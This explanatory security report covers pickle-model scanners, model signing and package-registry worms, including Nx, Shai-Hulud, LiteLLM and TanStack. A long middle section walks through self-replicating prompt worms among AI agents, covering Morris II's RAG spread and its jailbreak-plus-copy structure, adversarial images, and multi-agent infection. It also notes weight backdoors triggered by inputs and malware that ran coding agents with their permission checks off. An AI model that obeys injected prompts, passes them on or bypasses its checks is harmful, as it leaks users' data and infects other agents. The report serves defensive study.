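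Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious models, some of them synthetic, and 252 harmless ones. PickleBall, their own loader, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model and allows only the functions such a model should need.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
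| ModelScan | Reads the file | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows a fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 0 | 51 |

The scanners missed some malicious models because the files called dangerous functions missing from the scanner's list, and others because the files fetched the harmful part from a second file. ModelTracer watched for only four kinds of request to the operating system, so it missed models that quietly read or changed files. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) argues that lists of forbidden and permitted functions are inherently incomplete. According to JFrog, Hugging Face added JFrog's scanner in 2025, but combining scanners helps only to the extent that they miss different things.

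PyTorch made its restricted loader the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. The loader is safer than a scanner, but it allows only a short list of functions and so blocks many useful models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular collections that contained only pickle models and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would block. Some libraries turn the loader off so that their models will load, and their users then depend on scanners again.

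*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) describes an attack that got past the restricted loader, which had a perfect score until then. The researchers believe their attack is the first to do so. It abuses a component that the loader already trusts, so checking the component's name does not expose the attack. It also evaded the tested scanners 63% of the time. The researchers proposed changes that improved detection, but a user who has to load a pickle file from a stranger still has good reason to do so in a sandbox without passwords or network access.

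### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to keep code out of model weight files. A safetensors file stores the weights as plain numbers and has no instruction for calling a function, so loading it cannot run code the way loading a pickle file can. It therefore doesn't need to be checked against a list of dangerous functions. Independent auditors have reviewed the format.

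Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. The model's design usually comes from a software library, which can itself be malicious, as in the torchtriton and Ultralytics cases. Publishers also often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so a program that loads the old file is still exposed. Even when a large company releases a model as safetensors, people who adapt it sometimes republish it with a pickle file that records their training settings.

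Adoption of model formats safer than pickle has been slow. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and users downloaded those repositories over 2.1 billion times a month. About 21% had only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Downloads of pickle models were still rising.

### Trusted publishing and attestations

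The main defence for packages has been to remove the long-lived passwords that attackers steal. Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, lets a maintainer record which repository and workflow may publish a project. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying it. PyPI checks the statement against the maintainer's settings and returns a token that works only for that project and expires quickly, so an attacker who finds it later cannot use it.

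This would have prevented the attack on the lightning package in April 2026, in which, according to Nesbitt, an attacker used a leaked long-lived token. It does not help when an attacker takes over the workflow, because the request to PyPI then comes from the right place. Another attacker published a malicious version of the package elementary-data that month, ten minutes after posting a comment that the project's workflow mistakenly ran as a command. Three weeks earlier, a tool that looks for insecure workflows had flagged the exact line in a scan Nesbitt ran for his study. He recommends that projects also build the package in a separate task from the one that publishes it, and require a person to approve each release.

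PyPI added provenance attestations on 14 November 2024, less than three weeks before the Ultralytics attack. PyPI (2024) said that projects had already published more than 20,000 of them. The attestations replaced PGP signatures, an older system that PyPI had dropped. Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build the new system, said in *Attestations* (2024) that most projects already using trusted publishing could produce them without changing anything.

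The attestations use Sigstore, a set of free signing tools that tie a signature to the workflow's identity and record it in a public log. Maintainers have no permanent signing key that an attacker could steal and keep using, as the Stuxnet attackers did with Realtek's. But users benefit only if someone checks the attestations. Lock files record exactly which packages a project uses, and snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a lock file format that can include this information. If an attacker uploads a release directly, as happened with Ultralytics 8.3.45, the missing attestation then stands out.

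Trusted publishing's share of files uploaded to PyPI rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). More than 50,000 projects were using it by the end of 2025, and 17% of that year's uploads had an attestation (PyPI, 2025). By July 2026, the registries for JavaScript, Rust and Ruby also supported it, according to the abstract of a EuroPython talk, *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), which questioned the value of trusted publishing's green checkmark.

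Most Python projects still haven't switched to trusted publishing. Nesbitt scanned public repositories in May 2026 and found about 56,000 that published to PyPI with the standard GitHub tool. Only about 22% of them, or roughly 12,000, used trusted publishing. The rest kept a long-lived token, including some whose packages have hundreds of millions of downloads a month. PyPI's own count is much higher, at 50,000 projects using trusted publishing. One repository can hold several projects, and some projects publish from other services, but that may not explain the whole difference. Even 50,000 is only about 6% of the 864,000 packages that Nesbitt counted on PyPI.

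PyPI also removes malware after people report it, and in 2025 it handled 66% of reports within four hours. That can be too slow for a popular package. In March 2026, users downloaded malicious versions of LiteLLM over 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them (PyPI, 2026).

### Model signing

PyPI's attestations do not cover models on Hugging Face. Often one team trains a model and another uses it, and Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues point out that model-sharing sites gave users no way to tell whether an uploaded model matched what its makers intended (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). In April 2025, through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), they announced a tool for signing models. Staff at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work.

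A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover them all. The signing program lists the digests of all the files and signs the list, so the user's check fails if anyone has changed a listed file. The signer can use Sigstore, a certificate or their own key. Signing a model before uploading it also lets users detect tampering by someone who breaks into the hosting site, a realistic concern after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

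Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it, puts it into an application or uses it to train another model. HiddenLayer names NVIDIA's NGC catalogue as an early adopter of the standard. Zhao and colleagues counted 759 models in that catalogue in July 2024, compared with about 752,000 on Hugging Face.

As with other software, a valid signature does not show that a model is safe. The standard accepts any file format, so a signed pickle file can still run malicious code when it loads. A signature also does not reveal behaviour that training has put into the weights. If an attacker tampers with the training data or the training system, the model may behave normally until its input contains a trigger. The maker can then sign it in good faith, and every later signature check will succeed. Google acknowledges that its guarantee assumes a trustworthy training system.

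Safetensors and pickle scanners do not solve this problem either, because the harmful behaviour comes from the model's weights and needs no hidden code. Reviewers can look for a backdoor in a program by reading its source code, but Google describes a model as an "uninspectable collection of weights". Google wants to extend signing to datasets, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes tamper-proof records of how models are made. Once somebody notices that a model behaves badly, such records could help investigators trace the problem to the data that caused it, much as attestations helped them trace the Ultralytics attack.

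## Prompts that copy themselves between AI agents, 2024 to January 2026

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed that a worm consisting only of a self-replicating prompt could spread between AI agents. It did not need to run hostile code on a computer, as malicious packages and pickle files do. They named it Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988 and reported it to Google. On 30 January 2024, Google classified the behaviour as intended, although its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, asked for a meeting.

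In its simplest form, a self-replicating prompt is an input x for which a model G satisfies G(x) → x, so that the output is the input again. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues gave a fuller definition, in which ‖ joins pieces of text:

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Here j is a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to disregard its rules), r is the instruction to copy, m is a harmful task, and p₂ is the result of that task, such as a list of stolen phone numbers. The rest is ordinary text before and after. Because the output repeats j, r and m unchanged, it can infect the next model that reads it.

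### Morris II

Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on email assistants that they had written themselves and ran in a laboratory. They gave it two ways to spread. One exploits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique in which a program stores documents in a database and adds the most relevant ones to the model's context window. An email assistant can use RAG to base its replies on earlier correspondence. The worm then spreads as follows:

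1. The attacker emails a self-replicating prompt to a user, whose assistant stores the message in its database.
2. Somebody else emails the same user. The assistant searches the database for related messages and happens to retrieve the attacker's.
3. The model follows the prompt and writes a reply containing a copy of it, along with private details from the other retrieved emails.
4. The assistant sends the reply, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

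The 2024 test used 50 real emails from one researcher's account. The researchers varied how many stored emails the assistant retrieved for each reply, from 5 to 50. They counted the worm as copied only if its text came out exactly the same, but counted the theft as successful if even one private detail leaked. The chance that a reply spreads the worm is the chance of retrieving it multiplied by the chance that the model then copies it and leaks data. The results for Google's Gemini Pro were:

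| Emails retrieved | Chance of retrieving the worm | Chance that the model copies it and leaks data | Replies that spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 1 in 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 1 in 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about 1 in 10 |

Retrieving more emails made the worm more likely to be among them, but made the model less likely to copy it faithfully. The worm therefore spread best when the assistant retrieved a moderate number. The "1 in 2" figure looks optimistic, because it requires both chances to be near their maximum at once. ChatGPT 4.0 copied the worm every time when the assistant retrieved 5 to 10 emails and less reliably with more. The reported ranges for larger numbers overlap, so the size of the decline is unclear.

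For the 2025 version, Cohen and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron and reported that the worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected client compromised 20 others within one to three days. At one infection per five emails, infecting 20 clients would take 100 emails, or 33 to 100 a day, each to someone not yet infected. Few people write that many, but a fully automatic assistant for a busy account might.

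The worm can also spread through assistants that let the model's output decide what the program does next. The researchers' assistant asked LLaVA, an open-weight model that reads both images and text, to classify each email as spam, something to answer or something to forward. LLaVA classified a drone maker's advertisement as spam. After the researchers changed the pixels of the attached picture too slightly to notice, LLaVA classified the email as something to forward. The assistant then sent it to contacts that LLaVA had chosen, and each assistant that received it would do the same.

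This method requires more knowledge than the RAG method, because the attacker has to study the assistant's code and have a copy of the model, or of one similar enough for the picture to work on both. The researchers did not measure how often the prompt spread, reasoning that the forwarding instruction guaranteed it would. They measured only which contacts LLaVA chose, and found that a contact's position in the list of recent emails strongly affected the choice.

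Egress rules would not help much against either method, because an email assistant has to be able to write to its owner's contacts.

### Agent Smith

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied how fast a malicious image could spread among agents. They simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, each with a record of recent chats and an album of recently seen images. In each round the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album, wrote a question about it and sent both to its partner, which saved the image and answered.

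The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to pick it from their albums, and so that it would make them ask harmful questions and give harmful answers. They placed it in one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected.

Their model of the outbreak has two main parameters. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects a partner it questions, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Then

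c in the next round = (1 − γ)c + βc(1 − c)/2

β is divided by two because an agent asks the questions in only half of its chats. Early in the outbreak, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds, so the reproduction number is R = β/(2γ). If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R is 4, and the outbreak levels off with 75% of agents infected. If a defence raises γ to 0.4, R falls to 1 and the infection dies out.

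An agent loses the image when newer ones push it out of the album, so a shorter album raises γ. Gu and colleagues proved that any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ ends the outbreak, but left open how to build one. A larger population gives little protection, because the time to infect it grows only with the logarithm of its size. With β at 1 and γ at 0, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

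The simulation favored the attacker. Every agent ran the same model, so an image tuned to that model could work on all of them, and the agents chatted constantly with random partners. Deployed agents run various models and mostly contact the same few others.

### Prompt Infection

Agents that cooperate inside one application trust each other more than unrelated agents do. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated applications built as a chain of agents. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and others with roles such as strategist, summariser and writer refined the result. The researchers hid a malicious prompt in the document, so only the first agent read it directly. They tested 360 combinations of a user request and an attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and compared a self-replicating prompt with one that did not copy itself.

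When every agent could see the full message history, the self-replicating prompt usually succeeded more often than the ordinary one. The exception was data theft in longer chains, where the ordinary prompt did better, probably because copying the prompt gave each agent another task it could get wrong. Limiting each agent to part of the history made the self-replicating prompt succeed about 20% less often but did not stop it, while the ordinary prompt rarely got past the second agent.

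The attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, the less capable model. GPT-3.5 often failed to carry out the attack properly, for example by copying the prompt incompletely, whereas GPT-4o followed the prompt accurately once infected.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Each agent remembered past conversations but retrieved only three memories at a time, partly according to how important the model rated them. GPT-4o rated the malicious prompt's importance at 1.94 out of 10 on average, and the infection died out after three turns. The researchers then added a sentence that made the model rate the prompt at 10, which made agents more likely to retrieve it. With this change, the infection reached everyone in a town of 10 in 4.7 turns on average, and everyone in a town of 20 in 6.3.

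Their proposed defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name before each message so that the next agent can tell it did not come from the user. Tagging alone cut the attacks' success rate by only 5%. It stopped every attack they tried when combined with a method that marks agents' text with a special symbol, and cut the success rate to 3% when combined with an instruction to disregard changes to the user's request. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand, and they warn that attacks generated by an algorithm can get past such defences.

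### Promptware

By January 2026, researchers had demonstrated attacks on many commercial assistants. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all label that hides how much these attacks have changed. Their co-authors are the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, who also worked on Morris II. They call malware that starts with a prompt "promptware" and divide its attacks into seven stages, like those that security teams use for ordinary malware:

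- Initial access: the malicious text enters the model's context window.
- Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do things it would normally refuse.
- Reconnaissance: the prompt has the model find out what tools and data it can reach.
- Persistence: the text stays in a database or in the assistant's memory, ready for later sessions.
- Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
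- Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices.
- Action on the objective: the attack does its harm, such as stealing data or running code.

An attack can skip stages. Reconnaissance comes after entry because the prompt can make the model do the scouting, whereas ordinary attackers scout beforehand. Command and control requires persistence, and Brodt and colleagues found only two attacks that achieved it through prompts alone. Morris II covers five stages, but it persists weakly because it takes effect only when a database search retrieves it. A prompt saved in an assistant's long-term memory persists more strongly because it enters every later session.

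Brodt and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Lateral movement appeared in none of the 3 from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024 and 8 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Only four of these 11 were worms that copied themselves from victim to victim: Morris II, Prompt Infection, AgentHopper (which spread through code repositories in December 2025) and ZombieAgent (which targeted ChatGPT in January 2026). In another four, the attack abused permissions that an assistant already had, for example to control other applications on the same device.

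The sample is a selection of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the rising share does not measure how common such attacks are among criminals. It does show that researchers kept finding new ways for prompts to spread. The count of attacks with four or more stages is also slightly uncertain, because the abstract gives at least 21 and the detailed breakdown adds up to 22.

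### Whether the simulations carry over to real systems

Sceptics can fairly say that the 2024 experiments were small and that their designs suited the attacker. Morris II attacked an assistant that stored every email and sent replies without asking anyone. Agent Smith used a million copies of one model, and the town in Prompt Infection started with an agent whose instructions the researchers had already replaced. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Morris II is "zero-click" only if the application automatically stores, retrieves and processes the malicious message. It also notes that the work showed such a worm was feasible, but that nobody had observed one on public email systems.

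Cohen and colleagues conceded that a person who checks each draft could spot the copied text and stop the worm. But they argued that designers should not rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses, and that fully automatic assistants have no person checking drafts. They expected such worms in real products within two or three years, because companies were already connecting assistants to email, phones and cars.

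Later events have supported the mechanism more than the numbers. Commercial assistants gained the features that the experiments assumed. In EchoLeak, a June 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Brodt and colleagues include, one malicious email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. EchoLeak did not copy itself, but it shows that the early steps of Morris II worked on a widely used product. The first claim of a complete self-replicating chain in a production-scale system came in March 2026 with *AgentWorm*, which a later section covers.

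The models in the 2024 experiments are obsolete, so the success rates of attacks on them are a poor guide to today's. A particular jailbreak usually stops working as makers update their models, but finding a new one has not been hard so far. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the Morris II attack still worked on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026) reports that malicious instructions in messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time.

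### Why filters miss reworded prompts

Antivirus programs can recognise known malware by sequences of code, but a prompt works through its meaning, which an attacker can express in many ways. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can swap in any jailbreak that works and any harmful task, so many different texts can launch the same worm. The attacker can also hide instructions in an image or encoded text that the model can read but people cannot.

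In Lee and Tiwari's tests, marking agents' text with a symbol, a filter-like defence, stopped every attack at first, even without tagging. After the researchers changed how they wrote the prompt, 76% of attacks succeeded. Trained classifiers that look for suspicious text are more flexible, but Brodt and colleagues rate their upkeep as high because developers must keep adapting them to new attacks.

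Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector, Virtual Donkey, that compares a model's input with its output and raises an alarm if the two are too similar, so it does not need to know the worm's wording. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. It also worked on jailbreaks and emails it had not seen. The false alarms matter because worms are rare. If one email in 10,000 carries a worm, the detector raises about 150 false alarms for each real one.

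Virtual Donkey works because a worm's output resembles its input. A worm could weaken that resemblance by getting each model to reword the instructions before passing them on. A detector that compares meanings could still catch it, but ordinary replies often repeat the meaning of the email they answer, so lowering the detection threshold would cause more false alarms. The 2024 paper suggested having the assistant rephrase all its output to break up exact copies, but a rephrasing that preserves the message may also preserve the instruction.

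### Separating instructions from data

Filters detect malicious text, while structural defences prevent text from an untrusted source from acting as an instruction, whatever its wording. Brodt and colleagues describe two such defences. The first uses one model to handle the user's request and another to read untrusted content. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the model that controls the tools can tell the other model to write the summary and show it to the user, without reading the email itself. A malicious sentence in the email may spoil the summary, but it can't make the assistant send anything. The second defence changes the model's internal representation of the text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and developers can transform those numbers differently for instructions and for data so that the model can tell them apart.

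Weaker measures, such as the tags for outside text that *A2AS* (2025) describes, do not create the boundary that David C said models lack. A plan-then-execute design is stricter, because the assistant fixes its list of actions from the user's request before it reads anything from outside. Injected text then can't add an action, but it may still change the details of a planned one, such as the contents of an email. Brodt and colleagues rated the costs of these defences as follows:

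| Defence | Loss of usefulness | Effort to build | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for malicious text | Low | Low | High |
| Detector for copied text | Low | Low | High |
| Marking outside text as data | Low | Low | Low |
| Plan-then-execute | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separating instructions from data | High | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Of the five, they class only separation as preventing an attack, while the others make it less likely or limit it afterwards. The rule that makes separation safe also makes an assistant less useful. People want an assistant that can read "please send the contract to our new lawyer" in a colleague's email and do it, but a strictly separated assistant can't, because that request is in untrusted text. Separation also makes it harder to carry information from one part of a conversation to another, and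 developers have to route each new feature through the controlling model.

Designers can lose less functionality by restricting only the steps a worm needs to spread. An assistant could ask its owner before sending a message that draws on a stranger's text, which interrupts the owner but keeps the feature. It could also stop adding incoming emails to its database, as Cohen and colleagues suggested, but its replies would then not reflect recent correspondence.

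*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that rules written into an agent's instructions fail because they "operate at the layer attackers manipulate", while four defences built into the surrounding system cut the overall success rate of injections to 4.2%. If that rate applied to messages between agents, an infected agent would have to make about 24 contacts before clean-up to infect one other agent on average, a reproduction number of one. At the 31% success rate for messages between agents, it would need about three.

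## Worms in package registries and the limits of signed releases, from August 2025

The self-replicating prompts of 2024 spread mainly in laboratories, but from September 2025 worms made of ordinary code spread through the JavaScript registry npm and infected hundreds of packages in use. The worms stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected releases of those developers' packages. npm accepted the uploads because they came from real accounts, just as computers in 1988 accepted passwords guessed by the Morris worm. Signing and provenance attestations help only if they give users information that a thief with the right credentials cannot fake.

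### How a worm spreads through a registry

Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes a cycle that needs no help from the attacker once the first package is infected:

1. A developer or a build server installs an infected package. npm lets packages run a script during installation, so the malware can start before anyone uses the package.
2. The malware searches the machine for credentials, including npm tokens, GitHub tokens and keys for cloud services.
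3. It uses the publishing credentials to find every package the victim can publish, adds itself to them and releases new versions.
4. Other people install the new versions, often automatically, and the cycle starts again.

This is a passive worm, because it waits for people to come to it. Its reproduction number is another product:

R = packages per victim × installs per hour × share of installers who can publish × hours until removal

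Suppose a typical victim can publish 5 packages, each infected release gets 20 installs an hour, 1% of installers have publishing credentials the worm can use, and the registry removes the releases after 5 hours. Then R = 5 × 20 × 0.01 × 5 = 5. Removal after half an hour would reduce R to 0.5, and the outbreak would die out. These inputs are invented, and real ones vary enormously because one popular package can reach more developers than a thousand obscure ones.

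### Nx, August 2025

Developers download Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, millions of times a week. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, dates the first malicious version of Nx to about 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025 and says the malicious versions remained available for just over five hours. A personal blog post, *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), gives the figure as four hours.

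According to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, which cites the official advisory, the attacker exploited a flaw in one of Nx's GitHub workflows to steal an npm publishing token. BeyondMachines dates the flaw to 21 August, five days before the attack. The attacker then uploaded the malicious versions directly to npm without changing Nx's source code.

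The malware ran during installation and looked for AI coding agents on the victim's machine. Snyk names Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q. The malware started these agents with their permission checks switched off and had them search the disk for sensitive files. Kurmi called this the first known case of malware using AI tools in this way. An agent is useful to an attacker because it already has access to its owner's files and normally reads them, so a security program may not flag the activity.

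The malware then uploaded what it had collected to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. BeyondMachines reports that Wiz found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files there. GitHub disabled the repositories at 9:00 UTC on 27 August, according to CyberInsider, more than ten hours after the attack began. On 28 and 29 August, an attacker used tokens that had already leaked to make some victims' private repositories public. The blog post's totals of 2,180 affected accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories may include this second phase.

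The Nx malware was a trojan, not a worm, because it did not publish infected versions of its victims' own packages, though it collected the tokens it would have needed to do so.

### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

The first widespread npm worm appeared less than three weeks later. It published stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories named Shai-Hulud, which gave the worm its name. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of it on 14 September and traced it to one maintainer's compromised account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*.

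Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September. These briefly included several from CrowdStrike, a security firm that had helped investigate the SolarWinds attack. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), put the count at more than 500 by 23 September. Part of the increase may be due to researchers finding older infections rather than to new spread.

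GitHub said it removed the 500 packages immediately, but the published counts do not show how long each infected release had been available. Xavier René-Corail, who leads security research at GitHub, said the worm could have caused "an endless stream of attacks" without quick action, and noted that it stole several types of credential, not only npm tokens. Removing every infected package therefore stops the spread but leaves attackers with working keys to other services, and CISA advised developers to replace all their credentials.

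A second wave followed in November. In *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, an analysis for the consultancy Kroll, Hicks (2025) considered the public exposure of secrets the wave's greatest danger. The worm posted secrets publicly, including keys for GitHub, npm and the three largest cloud services, so any other criminal who found them could use them too.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

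In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP moved from one software project to the next by a similar method, but people chose the targets. The group started with Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known security flaws. On 19 March, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, it used a hijacked service account (an account for automated tasks) to release a poisoned version of Trivy. It also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the GitHub component that projects use to run the scanner. A tag is a label that its owner can move from one version of the code to another, so projects that asked for a version they had used for months received the attackers' code.

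Trivy was a good first target because projects run it automatically on build servers, which often hold publishing credentials. On 23 March the group also compromised KICS, another security scanner, according to Datadog Security Labs.

The attackers next compromised LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program send requests to over 100 language models in one format. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports finding it in 36% of cloud environments. Its users often keep keys for several AI providers in the same place. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build process installed the newest version of Trivy on every run, without checking the file against a known digest. The poisoned Trivy exposed a token for uploading to PyPI, which the attackers used on 24 March to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

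The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded one part of LiteLLM. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program. The malware stole passwords and keys, and The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that it could also spread across Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers together.

A bug in the malware's startup code led to its discovery. The code launched another copy of Python, which ran the same code and launched another. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the copies used up the memory of a computer belonging to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, who then found the malicious file. Willison (2026) reproduces part of McMahon's conversation with the AI model Claude, which confirmed the malware in an isolated container and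 suggested whom to contact at PyPI. Trend Micro argued that nobody would have noticed the malware without the bug, though other researchers might have found it later.

The attackers also tried to slow the response. According to Integrity360, they flooded the public GitHub report of the problem with spam and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close it.

Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Wiz says they appeared at about 8:30 and PyPI blocked them at 11:25, nearly three hours later. PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the most reliable because PyPI keeps the records of uploads and blocks.

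Other evidence also suggests that the malware was available for more than 40 minutes. Integrity360 dates McMahon's discovery to 11:48 and the block to 13:38. PyPI was still serving the malware when Claude checked a fresh download for McMahon, which could not have happened if PyPI had blocked it by about 11:20. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed an unpinned version between 10:39 and 16:00 to check whether they were affected.

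In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Corgea (2026), another security company, warned against reading too much into these figures, because a company's domain can appear in stolen data without the attackers having entered its systems.

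### Worms with valid provenance, May to August 2026

The malicious Nx releases and LiteLLM's March releases did not come from the projects' own build processes, so a provenance check could have exposed them. TeamPCP avoided this means of detection on 11 May 2026, when it attacked TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript libraries. A new variant of the worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. One of the packages has over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

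Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the attackers got in through TanStack's automated workflows. They did not need a stolen password. Kurmi (2026) reports that they took over the short-lived credentials a workflow uses to identify itself to other services, and published through the project's normal release process.

The malicious packages therefore carried valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a build system resists tampering. Level 3 requires strong separation between builds and protection against forged attestations. The attestations were accurate because TanStack's workflow had built the packages.

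CybelAngel and Unit 42 describe the TanStack packages as the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance. A malicious release of Ultralytics, version 8.3.41, had already appeared on PyPI with an accurate attestation in December 2024. Unlike that release, the TanStack packages contained a worm, so each victim with publishing rights could pass it on.

An outside researcher noticed the TanStack releases within twenty minutes, according to AppSec Santa (2026). The campaign still reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including the library of the French AI company Mistral, according to LiteLLM (2026). The worm's source code became public on 12 May, and Unit 42 says other attackers soon made copies, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for later waves.

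ChainDrop, a related worm, appeared in early August. Muncaster (2026) reported over 400 affected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, cited a much higher count from the security company Aikido. The attackers had taken over GitHub accounts connected to popular caching libraries. Harness found that some ChainDrop packages had valid provenance, so the TanStack result was not unique.

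Malware scanning at the registry did not reliably catch known worms either. In September, Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that npm's scanning had missed it.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new protections: releases came from a private repository through trusted publishing, the project signed its container images, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On 21 October 2026, attackers still released a malicious version, 1.107.0, which LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published".

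The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis, which LiteLLM published on 23 October:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a file containing the master key for an experimental AI agent platform to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform used a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the organisation, which gave the attacker full access to all of LiteLLM's repositories.
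3. The attacker ran workflows that stole similar tokens from two engineers.
4. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could release fixes together. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

Help Net Security reported an earlier explanation that the tokens came from LiteLLM's logs, where Claude Code had sometimes included them in its output. LiteLLM later warned that some of its first assumptions were inaccurate or incomplete and called the 23 October analysis the authoritative account.

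The attacker also altered the release workflow to take source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm. The workflow then built and signed compromised packages, although the source code published under LiteLLM's own name was clean. The attacker then deleted workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

The malicious LiteLLM release was on PyPI from 11:39 to about 13:20 UTC. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, The Vanguard USA reports. Security companies identified the release as malicious within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). If downloads arrived at a steady rate, about 2,900 came in those six minutes and the remaining 94% or so came afterward, so faster blocking would have prevented more theft than faster detection. Within about four and a half hours of receiving the stolen data, the attacker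 was testing cloud keys to see which AI models they could reach.

### AI coding tools as the way in

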